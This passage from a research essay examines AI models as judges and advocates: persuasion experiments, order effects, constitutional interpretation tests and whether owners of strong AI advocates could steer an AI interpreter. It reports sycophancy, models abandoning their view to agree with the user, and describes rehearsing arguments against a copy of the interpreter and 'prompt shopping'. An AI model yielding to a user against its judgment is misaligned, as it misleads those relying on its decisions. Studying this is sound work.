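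The lowest averages slightly overstate the effect. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times before each judge in each version of the experiment, and the measure counts any departure from an even split as persuasion. A judge that decided by coin toss would typically split the wins 54 to 46 and score about 0.04. For every judge, significance tests ruled out luck as the whole explanation, but part of a score of 0.08 is probably noise.

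A score above zero is not a fault in itself. A hearing would be pointless if nothing a party said could change the result, and an advocate may win by raising a good point the judge would otherwise have missed. Suttle and Lillis did not name a correct score, and called the question of how much is too much "ultimately a political question".

The cases were deliberately hard, so the figures are weak evidence about routine disputes, where the law leaves less room for argument. But the advocates could not dispute the facts, which came from the judgments, or respond to each other. A better advocate might therefore gain more in a full trial, where it could also use evidence and cross-examination.

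### Firm judgement or failure to tell arguments apart

A judge might get a low score because it reads the lease, concludes that the tenant is right and holds to that view whoever argues, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and in effect guesses. In both cases each advocate would win half its contests and the judge would score zero, but a judge that guesses is useless.

To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials. Each model first decided the cases from the facts alone. It then got the same facts in a fresh prompt, along with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result and no opposing argument. A judge with a settled view of the case should usually keep to it, while one that cannot weigh arguments should tend to accept the only argument it sees.

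The table gives the results for seven of the 20 set-ups, using the arguments the advocates wrote from the facts alone. The two right-hand columns come from the follow-up experiments, and the last shows how often the result changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, average of all pairs | Win rate in the most unequal pair | Answer changed after a one-sided argument | Result changed when the order changed |
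|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in follow-ups), more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% | 82% | 27% |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 72% | 75% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 58% |

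GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average score, most likely because it could not tell the arguments apart rather than because it was the most independent judge. It changed its answer in 82 per cent of the one-sided trials and had a clear preference for one party in only 8 of the 15 cases.

The large commercial models changed their answers in only 7 to 19 per cent of the one-sided trials, and clearly favoured one side in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases. This is consistent with the models judging each case independently. Their decisions often differed from the real court's. Claude Sonnet clearly favoured one side in 13 cases and agreed with the court in only 6 of them, though the human judges had also disagreed on these cases.

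DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, behaved differently from both. It changed its answer in three-quarters of the one-sided trials, but it also distinguished sharply between strong and weak arguments: the strongest advocate won 90 per cent of its contests against the weakest. A better advocate has the greatest advantage before a judge like this, which can recognise a better argument and does not hold firmly to its own answers.

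The large commercial models sided with the strongest advocate more often than their resistance to one-sided arguments would suggest. Claude Sonnet abandoned its own view in only 11 per cent of the one-sided trials. If it had held its views as firmly when it heard both sides, the strongest advocate would have won nearly all the contests in which it argued for the side Claude Sonnet already favoured and at most about 11 per cent of the others, or about 56 per cent overall. In fact, the strongest advocate won 73 per cent. The results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini show the same discrepancy.

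One possible explanation is that a weak argument harms a side more than no argument. Another is that a model given two competing arguments compares them instead of deciding the case. Suttle and Lillis did not test either explanation, but if either is right, a model's firmness against a single advocate is a poor guide to how it will decide a contested hearing.

In a second form of the one-sided trials, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, followed by a user message with the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet changed its answer in 55 per cent of these trials, up from 11 per cent in the first form. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, did so in 88 per cent, up from 29, when it ran without reasoning. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often than in the first form.

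The researchers attributed the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. A hearing with two opposing advocates largely removes the problem because there is no single user to agree with. But an advocate who could return to the judge alone after the decision might do much better than one who had to argue in front of an opponent.

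### The order of the arguments

A judge's decision should not depend on which side it reads first. To test whether it did, Suttle and Lillis repeated all the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. They chose this pair because it had the widest gap in quality, so order should have mattered least. The winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of contests, depending on the judge.

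In the researchers' table, two of the 20 set-ups consistently leaned towards the party they read first and five towards the one they read second. Mistral Small found for the first party only 35 per cent of the time. But most of the reversals did not come from a consistent lean. GPT-5 nano found for the first party in 51 per cent of contests, yet it changed its decision in 58 per cent of them when the order changed, compared with about half for a judge that guessed.

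Models also vary from one run to the next, even with the same prompt. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw no arguments, it gave its usual answer to a case 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in up to about 15 per cent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). That is more than the 11 per cent of decisions that changed with the order, so Gemini's reversals may be ordinary variation.

However, order clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet. Swapping the order changed 18 per cent of its decisions, whereas two runs with the same order should disagree in no more than about 6 per cent of cases, because it gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time.

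### Legal substance or style

An AI judge may prefer a strong advocate because the advocate makes better legal points or because it makes the same points more fluently. Better legal points may lead to a better decision, but favoring fluency rewards the side that could pay for it.

The experiment helps to separate these explanations because some advocates had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which presumably included the best points on each side. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. It seemed to narrow the gap with 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant for any of them.

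Suttle and Lillis then had each of two advocate models argue against a copy of itself, where only one copy had seen the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. Its win rate ranged from 51 to 68 per cent, and only the 68 per cent result was statistically significant on its own. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1, which would be expected if it supplied points that the weaker model had missed. The researchers calculated that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance only 4 times in 1,000, but this assumes that the eight tests were independent, and they used the same two advocates and 15 cases.

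The researchers also compared the three countries. Models were probably trained on far more American law than Irish law, so if legal substance persuades them, the quality of an argument should matter more in American cases. Advocates did generally matter most in the American cases and least in the Irish ones, and the Irish score was lower than the American score in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the scores differed significantly between countries in only 13 of the 40. The researchers had also considered the opposite prediction, that a model would be easier to persuade when its training included less of a country's law. There were only five cases from each country, so the Irish cases may have been more one-sided.

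A third approach was to have two law graduates each read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both picked GPT-5.1 most often, as the judge models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the weakest.

The models may therefore respond to features of an argument that trained readers do not value. But each graduate saw each advocate in only 90 pairs, so a difference of a few points between two advocates could be due to chance. The two law graduates also disagreed too much about which argument was better to provide a firm standard for checking the models.

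Suttle and Lillis also used Claude Sonnet to count the separate points in each argument and to label the main one as resting on the text of the law, its purpose, its place in the legal system or precedent. Arguments that rested mainly on text did better than those that rested on purpose. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on text in 35 per cent of its arguments and GPT-4o in 14 per cent, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 won. But an advocate with no good argument from the text may fall back on purpose, so a weak case may explain both the choice of argument and the loss. The labels were also rough, as only half of Claude Sonnet's labels for the main argument matched those the researchers had settled on.

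The side that made more points won 55 to 59 per cent of the time before Alibaba's four Qwen judges, but only 43 to 45 per cent of the time before the two Gemini 3 Pro judges. An advocate who knew which model would decide could make more or fewer points to suit it, much as an Italian lawyer might learn what a particular rapporteur wants to read.

### Constitutional questions

Only some of those 15 cases could have involved a constitution, and the researchers did not report them separately. In a smaller test, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, two constitutional questions that had come before the US Supreme Court: whether states could ban abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb, and whether universities could consider race in admissions. They told the models to apply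 the law as of 1 June 2022, just before the Court changed its position on abortion and a year before it did so on admissions.

They asked each question with four different prompts. One named no method of interpretation. One asked for the liberal approach of two former justices, who read the Constitution as a document whose meaning can develop. The other two asked for originalism, which holds that the text keeps the meaning the public gave it when it was adopted. The shorter of these only named the method, while the longer one added that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges must then look to precedent and moral reasoning, among other things.

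| | Do bans on abortion before viability violate the Constitution? | Should the Court end the use of race in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Liberal approach | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, longer description | Yes | Yes |

The two models gave matching answers to each of the eight prompts, so the table covers both. When the prompt named no method, they followed the precedents of the time. Naming originalism reversed both answers, but the longer description of the same method changed the answer on abortion back. Whoever writes the instructions for an AI interpreter can therefore influence its answer before any advocate has argued. Coan and Surden concluded that a judge does not avoid value judgements by using a model, because somebody still has to choose the method and describe it.

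The researchers then gave the models standard counter-arguments to each answer, of a kind they thought any first-year law student could make. On abortion, for example, they pointed out that the Constitution does not mention it and that many states had banned it when they adopted the relevant amendment. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases.

The result is striking but shows less than it seems to. Coan and Surden wrote that their simulation was "not a robust experiment". Their prompt gave one side's arguments and then told the model to rewrite its decision, which a model could easily take as a request for a different answer. They did not test weak counter-arguments for comparison or include replies from an opponent. They wrote that a better test would give the models both parties' briefs and repeat each question hundreds or thousands of times, much as Suttle and Lillis later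 did for other legal questions.

The later one-sided trials suggest that the result depends heavily on the model and the set-up. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer, as in the constitutional test, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer after a single round of counter-arguments only about one time in ten, and GPT-5.1 at most about one time in nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer more than half the time. Nobody has tested these newer models on the same constitutional questions.

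### Judges that ask questions

In these experiments the judge only read what the advocates had written. An appeal judge can also interrupt, press an advocate on a weak point and notice an evasive answer, which might reduce a fluent advocate's advantage. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested whether models could question advocates as justices of the US Supreme Court do. Human raters sometimes preferred the models' questions to those the justices had actually asked. But all the simulated justices did badly when an advocate was deliberately provocative or adversarial, often failing to notice or challenge the behaviour. The study measured questions and not decisions, so it cannot show whether such an advocate would have won more often.

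A full hearing may still help a model decide well. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 acted as judge while another model, Qwen3.5-27B, argued for both the claimant and the defendant through stages of investigation, evidence and debate. Kimi K2.5's judgments scored higher with the hearing than without one. But the two sides were evenly matched because the same model argued for both, so the study does not show whether the gain would survive if one side had a much better advocate.

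### Comparison with human judges

Very few studies put human and AI judges through the same contest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) did so using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

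The human judges were Americans recruited online, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the pandemic. After a debate, they judged 70.1 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 69.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 70.7 per cent for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-4o judged 78.5 per cent correctly when the prompt told it to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs and the debaters knew that description. It judged 77.3 per cent correctly when the debaters did not know the description, so knowing the judge made little difference when both sides had the same knowledge.

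GPT-4o and the human judges were almost equally accurate, but they gave the same answer in only 67.9 per cent of debates. Two judges who were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors would agree in 58 per cent. GPT-4o therefore shared some of the human judges' mistakes, but its answers did not closely match theirs.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the strength of the advisers, for the AI judges only. With a single adviser, GPT-4o was more accurate when the adviser was a strong model and less accurate when it was a weak one. Qwen was swayed about equally by both, so it may have had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones, like the small models in the legal experiment. Debate made both judges steadier, though GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. The study measured accuracy on questions of fact, not how often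 a stronger advocate would win when there is no agreed answer.

One-sided argument swayed people too. When a human judge started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49 per cent of the time. Human judges changed their answers in 35 to 38 per cent of sessions with one adviser and in 24 to 28 per cent of debates. Hearing a second adviser therefore made people less likely to change their answers, as it did the models, at least on questions of this kind.

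*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found other resemblances by having models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. As psychologists have found with human jurors, the simulated jurors tended to hold on to their first impressions, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or harm the defence. But the simulation left out cross-examination and jury deliberation, which might have changed a weak first impression.

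None of this shows whether professional judges are more or less persuadable than the models. Suttle and Lillis left that comparison to future work and argued that it would need senior lawyers and judges, instead of the paid online participants used in most persuasion studies. Studies of human lawyers cannot replace that comparison, because in most of them lawyers and clients chose each other.

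## Could the owners of the strongest AI advocates steer an AI interpreter of a founding text?

Suppose a legal order gives an AI interpreter the last word on what its founding text means, and AI advocates argue each case before it. The owners of the strongest advocates would be steering the interpreter if they gradually changed its settled reading without anyone amending the text. The argument that they could do this has five premises.

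1. The text leaves real choices open.
2. The interpreter responds to advocacy beyond the merits of a case.
3. Some parties have much better advocates than others.
4. Rulings bind later ones, or at least influence them.
5. Nobody corrects a skewed reading quickly.

The argument depends on all five conditions. If the text settled every question, advocates would have no room to influence its interpretation. If both sides had equally good advocates, their efforts would roughly cancel out. If rulings did not last, repeated victories would not settle how the text is read.

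### How much does the text leave open?

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often AI models disagree about whether a response follows a rule. They took 56 principles from what Anthropic calls the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, and reworded each as a rule. One says that a response must encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five openly available models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

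The panel counts as divided if even one of its five models dissents, which makes the split look wider than it is. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, the panel would be divided in half of the conversations. For the panel to be divided in 85 per cent of them, each model would have to depart from the usual answer about 32 per cent of the time. The rules were also bare sentences, whereas judges read an old constitution alongside a long line of rulings that have settled many of its questions.

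Disagreement between models might mean that the text is open to several readings or that the models read badly. He et al. treat it as a problem to reduce. When they told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, the models generally disagreed less on the five most disputed rules, though only a few of the 12 methods helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that the models often disagree because several readings are defensible. They would worry more if every model agreed, because similar models might all choose the same one of several legitimate readings and make it look like the only one.

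Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, give the best reason to think that texts settle more than lawyers assume. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

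Models are less able to fill gaps in a constitution than in a contract. They have seen far fewer constitutions, so their expectations about what a missing provision would say are less reliable. The contract terms hidden from the models also had right answers, because the parties had agreed on them. Arbel and Hoffman accept that there is nothing to recover where the parties stayed silent because they disagreed, and they call these silences "true gaps". Constitutional drafters often settle on a general phrase because they disagree.

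Suttle and Lillis tested AI judges on 15 hard cases. Depending on the model, the judges significantly favoured one party in 40 to 93 per cent of the cases, regardless of who argued. That leaves advocates less room to change the outcome than the label "hard case" suggests. But the favoured party might still lose a third of the time. Each judge heard only about 40 contests per case in each version of the experiment, and the usual statistical test would count a split of 27 to 13 as a significant preference.

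The first premise therefore holds for some questions but not for many others. The questions the text leaves open matter most here, because parties have little reason to go to court when both can see the answer in the text.

### Does the interpreter respond to more than the merits?

The stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of contests on average before Suttle and Lillis's AI judges, and over 90 per cent in the most unequal case. Some of those wins may have come from better legal points. Steering an AI interpreter would require that something unrelated to the merits also affects the result.

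*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) provides clear evidence of this for older models. The study put 138 invented insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each question in nine ways. In one example, a contractor insured for "landscaping" has installed a trampoline in a garden, and the question is whether the policy covers a child's injury. The wordings included asking whether the contractor is covered, whether he is not covered, and whether the model disagrees that he is covered. A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

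The test is harsh, because people are also confused by questions such as whether they disagree that someone is not covered. Excluding the four wordings that most often produced the odd answer out, models were consistent about a third of the time. Most of the models were also small, or had received little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most capable commercial model in the group, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. Even the large commercial models that Suttle and Lillis tested changed 11 to 18 per cent of their decisions when the two sides swapped places, though some of that may have been ordinary variation.

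Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which an interested party rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. A formal hearing makes this harder, because the opponent can object to the wording and the interpreter's operator can insist on a standard form. Sensitivity to wording gives an advantage to a party that can discover in advance which wording works, but it favours nobody in particular if it shifts answers at random.

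### Who has the best advocates?

The developer of a closed model decides who can use it and at what price, so a company could have an advocate that its opponents cannot buy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long such a lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

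The four-month estimate may be too low for some purposes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that tests may overstate the gap, because testers who run open models through outside companies may be getting degraded versions. None of these figures measures skill at legal argument.

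We also can't tell from a lag in months how many cases a party would lose. The two advocates furthest apart in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, came out about 18 months apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out within two months of each other and were almost equally persuasive. Judging by that pair, a four-month lag should make little difference. But GPT-5.1 came out at about the same time as those two and was a stronger advocate than either, so release dates are only a rough guide to an advocate's strength. Timing also matters because a party needs the better advocate only on the day the interpreter decides an important question.

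Parties who use the same model can still have unequal advocates, because one can afford to run it longer. According to *The Epoch Brief*, demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If computing power stays scarce, a wealthy litigant could pay for hundreds of drafts and a poor one for only a few.

Cheap AI counsel has the opposite effect, which could be larger for people who now have no lawyer. An AI system could have taken notes for Helen Steel and David Morris during their trial against McDonald's and explained the rule of evidence that Morris misunderstood. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, models read contracts better than experienced lawyers did. AI could therefore bring litigants with no help closer to those with competent help, who could in turn fall further behind those who can afford the best.

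The most direct evidence of how unequal AI representation affects people comes from bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. The agents negotiated in four parallel markets without consulting their owners. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

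People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

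The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

This small trial used volunteers from the company that makes both models, and compared the company's best model with its smallest. No judge was involved, so the trial is better evidence about settlement than about interpretation. But people who cannot tell that their agent has done badly are unlikely to complain that their advocate was too weak.

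### Galanter's advantages before a machine

Galanter's nine advantages belonged to parties who dealt with human courts. Most of them do not depend on who the judge is.

| Repeat player's advantage | Before an AI interpreter |
|---|---|
| Foresight before a dispute arises | Survives, because a company still drafts the contracts and keeps the records |
| Cheaper expertise | Shrinks, because a one-shotter can use a capable model too |
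| Familiarity with people who run the courts | Mostly disappears |
| Reputation in bargaining | Survives, because opponents still learn who stands firm |
| Playing the odds | Survives, because an accident victim still has only one claim |
| Lobbying for better rules | Survives, with a new target in whoever trains and instructs the interpreter |
| Playing for rules in court | Survives and may grow |
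| Knowing which rules matter in practice | Shrinks a little, because a model can advise, but a company has its own records |
| Putting favourable rules into practice | Survives |

Of the advantages repeat players have, familiarity with the judge would change most under an AI interpreter. The Italian lawyers who kept meeting the same judges may have gained their trust or learned what they wanted. An interpreter that keeps no memory of earlier hearings cannot come to trust a lawyer it sees often. It might still respond to a famous name that appeared in its training text, but its operator could remove the names. Learning what persuades the interpreter would matter more, because a party with a copy of it could practise on that copy.

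Accurate prediction would also change which disputes reach the interpreter. In Priest and Klein's model, ordinary disputes go to trial because the two sides disagree about the likely result. If both sides can run a copy of the interpreter, they will usually agree on the likely result and settle. A larger share of the remaining disputes, and so of the precedents, would then involve a party that wants a ruling for its effect on later cases.

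### Rehearsing against a copy

Lawyers already rehearse before colleagues who play the judges, but the colleagues can only guess how the real judges will react. Suppose that a party has a weak case, a copy of the interpreter and an AI advocate that writes 20 different drafts. Each draft has a 10 per cent chance of changing the result in the party's favour, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

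1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A party would succeed 10 per cent of the time if it could submit only its first draft and 88 per cent of the time if it could rehearse.

This overstates the gain because the drafts are not independent. The same advocate wrote them all, about the same facts and the same text. If the interpreter is firm about a case, all 20 will probably fail, and if it is wavering, several will probably succeed. The value of rehearsal can therefore vary widely even if the average chance per draft stays at 10 per cent.

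| How the 10 per cent average arises | Success with one draft | Success with the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case gives each draft a 10% chance | 10% | 88% |
| Half of cases give each draft a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% | 49% |
| One case in five gives each draft a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% | 20% |
| One case in ten yields to any draft, the rest to none | 10% | 10% |

The figure of 88 per cent also depends on the assumption that a draft that wins in rehearsal will win at the hearing. If the interpreter instead finds for the party in one run out of ten, whatever the draft says, rehearsing twenty drafts once each would still produce at least one win 88 per cent of the time, but the chosen draft would have only a 10 per cent chance at the hearing. The party would have to test each draft many times to tell a good one from a lucky one. Testing twenty drafts 50 times each would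 take a thousand simulated hearings, which a company could afford more easily than a tenant if the briefs were long.

The opponent's brief also affects the result, and the rehearsing party can only guess what it will contain. If both sides rehearse, each loses part of its gain. Rehearsal is most useful to a party that has a copy of the interpreter when its opponent has none, or that can pay for far more runs.

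No published experiment has tested how much an advocate gains by rehearsing against a copy of the AI judge that will decide the case. Such an experiment would be cheap and would matter more to this argument than another comparison of advocates' general ability.

### Do rulings last, and can anyone correct them?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how human courts can limit how much one case settles. Judges can decide only the dispute in front of them, and some doctrines let a court put off a question until a suitable case arises. They worry that an AI system's first answer to an ambiguous question may become the accepted meaning without any such restraint. They point to social scientists who use models to label data, such as marking posts as toxic, and then treat those labels as fact in later analyses.

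A language model does not follow precedent unless someone sets it up to do so. As He and colleagues note, the methods developers use to train models on written principles have no equivalent of precedent or appellate review. An interpreter built that way might answer the same question differently next year, so an advocate's victory might not last. But people who live under a constitution need to know what it means, so they would press for consistency. The operator could supply earlier rulings with each new case or train later versions on them.

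There is modest evidence that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. When Suttle and Lillis showed AI judges their own earlier answer before a one-sided argument, 9 of the 20 set-ups became less likely to change their answers. One DeepSeek set-up changed its answer in 46 per cent of trials instead of 74. The Claude set-ups, however, became more likely to change theirs. The experiment did not include an instruction to follow a precedent, which is a stronger constraint than a model's earlier answer in a conversation.

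Binding rulings do not by themselves widen the better advocate's lead, but they make it permanent. If the advocate's owner wins 58 per cent of cases, its readings will prevail on about 58 of 100 questions, whether the interpreter decides them once or afresh every year. The lead grows if the owner's wins bind and its defeats do not, which can happen because the owner can return after losing while a one-shotter cannot. Suppose the owner can raise each lost question once more, with the same chance of success, and its opponents never reopen a question. Then its share of questions won rises from 50 per cent to 75, from 58 to 82, or from 70 to 91. These figures are too high in the same way as those in the rehearsal example, since a question the owner has lost once is probably harder than average.

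An AI interpreter's skewed readings could be corrected faster than those of a court whose judges serve for life. Its operator could rerun every past case with the advocates swapped and look for rulings that depended on who had argued which side. Whether anyone does this depends on the institution's design. Some designers would have good reason to make correction slow, because an official who can quickly reverse a skewed reading can also reverse one the government merely dislikes.

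Somebody must also notice the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that courts and other human institutions usually have identifiable authors who give traceable reasons, which lets rivals challenge them. They add that interpretation by a language model typically lacks these safeguards. An AI interpreter could publish its reasons, but when a question has several defensible answers, the reasons for a skewed ruling would look sound.

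### One hundred open questions

Suppose a founding text leaves 100 questions open, the interpreter settles each one once, and the same owner always has the stronger advocate. With equal advocates, the owner would win 50. At the measured win rates of 58, 70 and 90 per cent, it would win 8, 20 and 40 more.

The smallest of these advantages would be hard to detect. A party with no advantage would win 58 or more of 100 even contests about one time in 15, so no one could tell from the record alone whether the advocates had made the difference.

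The owner gains more if it can also choose which questions reach the interpreter, as the insurer did when it settled one parent's claim and fought the other's. Suppose that with equal advocates its chance of winning would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions, but that in 16 per cent of cases on each question its better advocate wins whatever the merits. Its chances then run from 16 to 100 per cent and average 58. Suppose also that the owner values a favourable ruling as much as it fears an unfavourable one. It then raises only the questions it is more likely to win than lose.

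| Owner's win rate if the interpreter hears all 100 | Lead (wins minus losses) | Questions the owner would choose to raise | Lead on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal advocates) | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 58% | 16 | 60 | 30 |
| 70% | 40 | 83 | 42 |
| 90% | 80 | 100 | 80 |

Choosing the questions matters most when the advocates are nearly equal. An owner with an ordinary advocate and full control over the questions gets a lead of 25, while an owner whose advocate wins 58 per cent of the time gets a lead of 16 without that control. At a 90 per cent win rate, choosing the questions adds nothing because every question is worth raising.

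This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 58 and 70 per cent rates come from 15 hard cases and arguments of at most 300 words. The 90 per cent rate comes from the most unequal pair of advocates before one of the most easily swayed judges. No owner would always face a weaker opponent, and few could keep others from raising the remaining questions.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

The text and the merits may influence the interpreter more than advocacy does. The large commercial models abandoned their own view in fewer than one in five of Suttle and Lillis's one-sided trials, except that Claude Sonnet did so more than half the time when it could see its earlier answer. Later models may be firmer. An interpreter given a long line of precedents and a fixed method would face fewer open questions than a model reading a bare rule. Advocacy could then affect some close cases without changing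 the general reading of the text.

Rivals may also have equally strong advocates. Governments, large companies, trade unions and campaign groups could all buy the best one available, so neither side would have an edge when two of them met. This protects against steering only if well-resourced parties are on both sides of a question. On the constitutional limit on punitive damages, for example, almost every large company had the same interest. Cheap advocates would help here, because a person with a small stake in a rule might argue for it if doing so cost almost nothing. But cheap advocates would not give that person a reason to refuse a generous settlement.

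The best-supported objection is that whoever trains the interpreter may matter more than any advocate. In He and colleagues' tests, all five models tended to read rules broadly, but how broadly depended on the model and the rule. Choosing a different model would therefore change some readings before anyone had argued. Further training can also change a single model's readings substantially. In Purushothama and colleagues' tests, one version of Google's small Gemma model, trained only to predict text, found the policyholder covered in 39 of the 138 insurance disputes. After Google had trained it to follow instructions, it found cover in 131. A majority of the human respondents found cover in 84. Gemma is a weak model by current standards, and a developer would presumably notice so large a shift in a serious interpreter, but a shift of a few percentage points might go unnoticed.

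Training also affects every question at once, including ones nobody has raised yet, whereas an advocate has to win them one at a time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts when users asked about divisive political topics. An interpreter that did this would favour one person's views, however good the opposing advocates were.

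For contracts, Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties name the model in advance, so that neither can pick a convenient one after a dispute arises. Drafters of a founding text could do the same, but they would be choosing for people who had no part in the decision, and advocates would have a fixed model to practice their arguments on. If the model's developer also sold AI advocates, it would know the interpreter better than any customer could and have the best copy to test arguments on.

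## What would narrow the gap between strong and weak parties?

A repeat player would keep most of its advantages under an AI interpreter, so the remedies proposed for human courts are worth examining first. In 1974 Galanter discussed four, one for each part of the legal system as he described it: better rules, more court capacity, more legal services and better-organised parties.

### Four routes to reform

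Courts look like a fairer place than legislatures for weak parties to seek better rules, because a company cannot bring all its resources to bear on a judge. But a court decides only the case in front of it, and it cannot raise taxes, set up an agency or check whether anyone obeys its ruling. Galanter quoted a lawyer for Mobilization for Youth, an anti-poverty organisation in New York, who observed that a welfare agency that loses a rule in court can replace it with a slightly different one with the same effect. New legislation can also achieve little. After the law gave tenants in Detroit new defences against eviction, landlords still got everything they asked for in 97 per cent of cases. Tenants raised the new defences in only 3 per cent, although researchers who studied the court believed that many more had valid ones.

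Galanter thought that most new rules make the law more complicated and leave people more dependent on professionals. In his 1976 article *Delivering Legality*, he made an exception for rules that reduce the need for a lawyer. Under a no-fault scheme, for example, an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the driver was careless.

Galanter imagined courts that heard every claim promptly and in full, to see what more court capacity could do. Claimants would no longer have to accept less to avoid a long wait. He also thought that neither side could then use settlements to avoid bad precedents. But the worked example of the firm that fights only its best cases suggests that a party still could, since that firm's trials were free and its settlements undiscounted.

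Courts could also become more active. In its early years, California's Industrial Accident Commission told injured workers their rights, filed their applications, had its own medical staff check their records and ran the hearings itself. Workers got their benefits at almost no cost. However, the commission gradually became like an ordinary passive court. Galanter expected lawyers to oppose attempts to make other courts more active.

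More legal services would lower costs and close much of the gap in expertise, but a client with a good lawyer still has only one case and fears losing it. The Mobilization for Youth lawyers drew part of their strength from acting for many people at once. One of them described how the Welfare Department could buy off a single claimant and keep its rule, but had to change its practice when the lawyers brought a thousand cases.

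One-shotters would gain that strength directly by organising. Tenants can form a union, and songwriters can assign their rights to a body that collects royalties too small for any of them to pursue alone. A class action, which combines many people's claims in one lawsuit, can have a similar effect without a permanent organisation. It also stops the company from spreading its risk over many separate cases. Galanter quoted an opponent of class actions who complained that a firm with assets of a billion dollars might face a claim for two billion, and would pay to avoid even a slight chance of losing.

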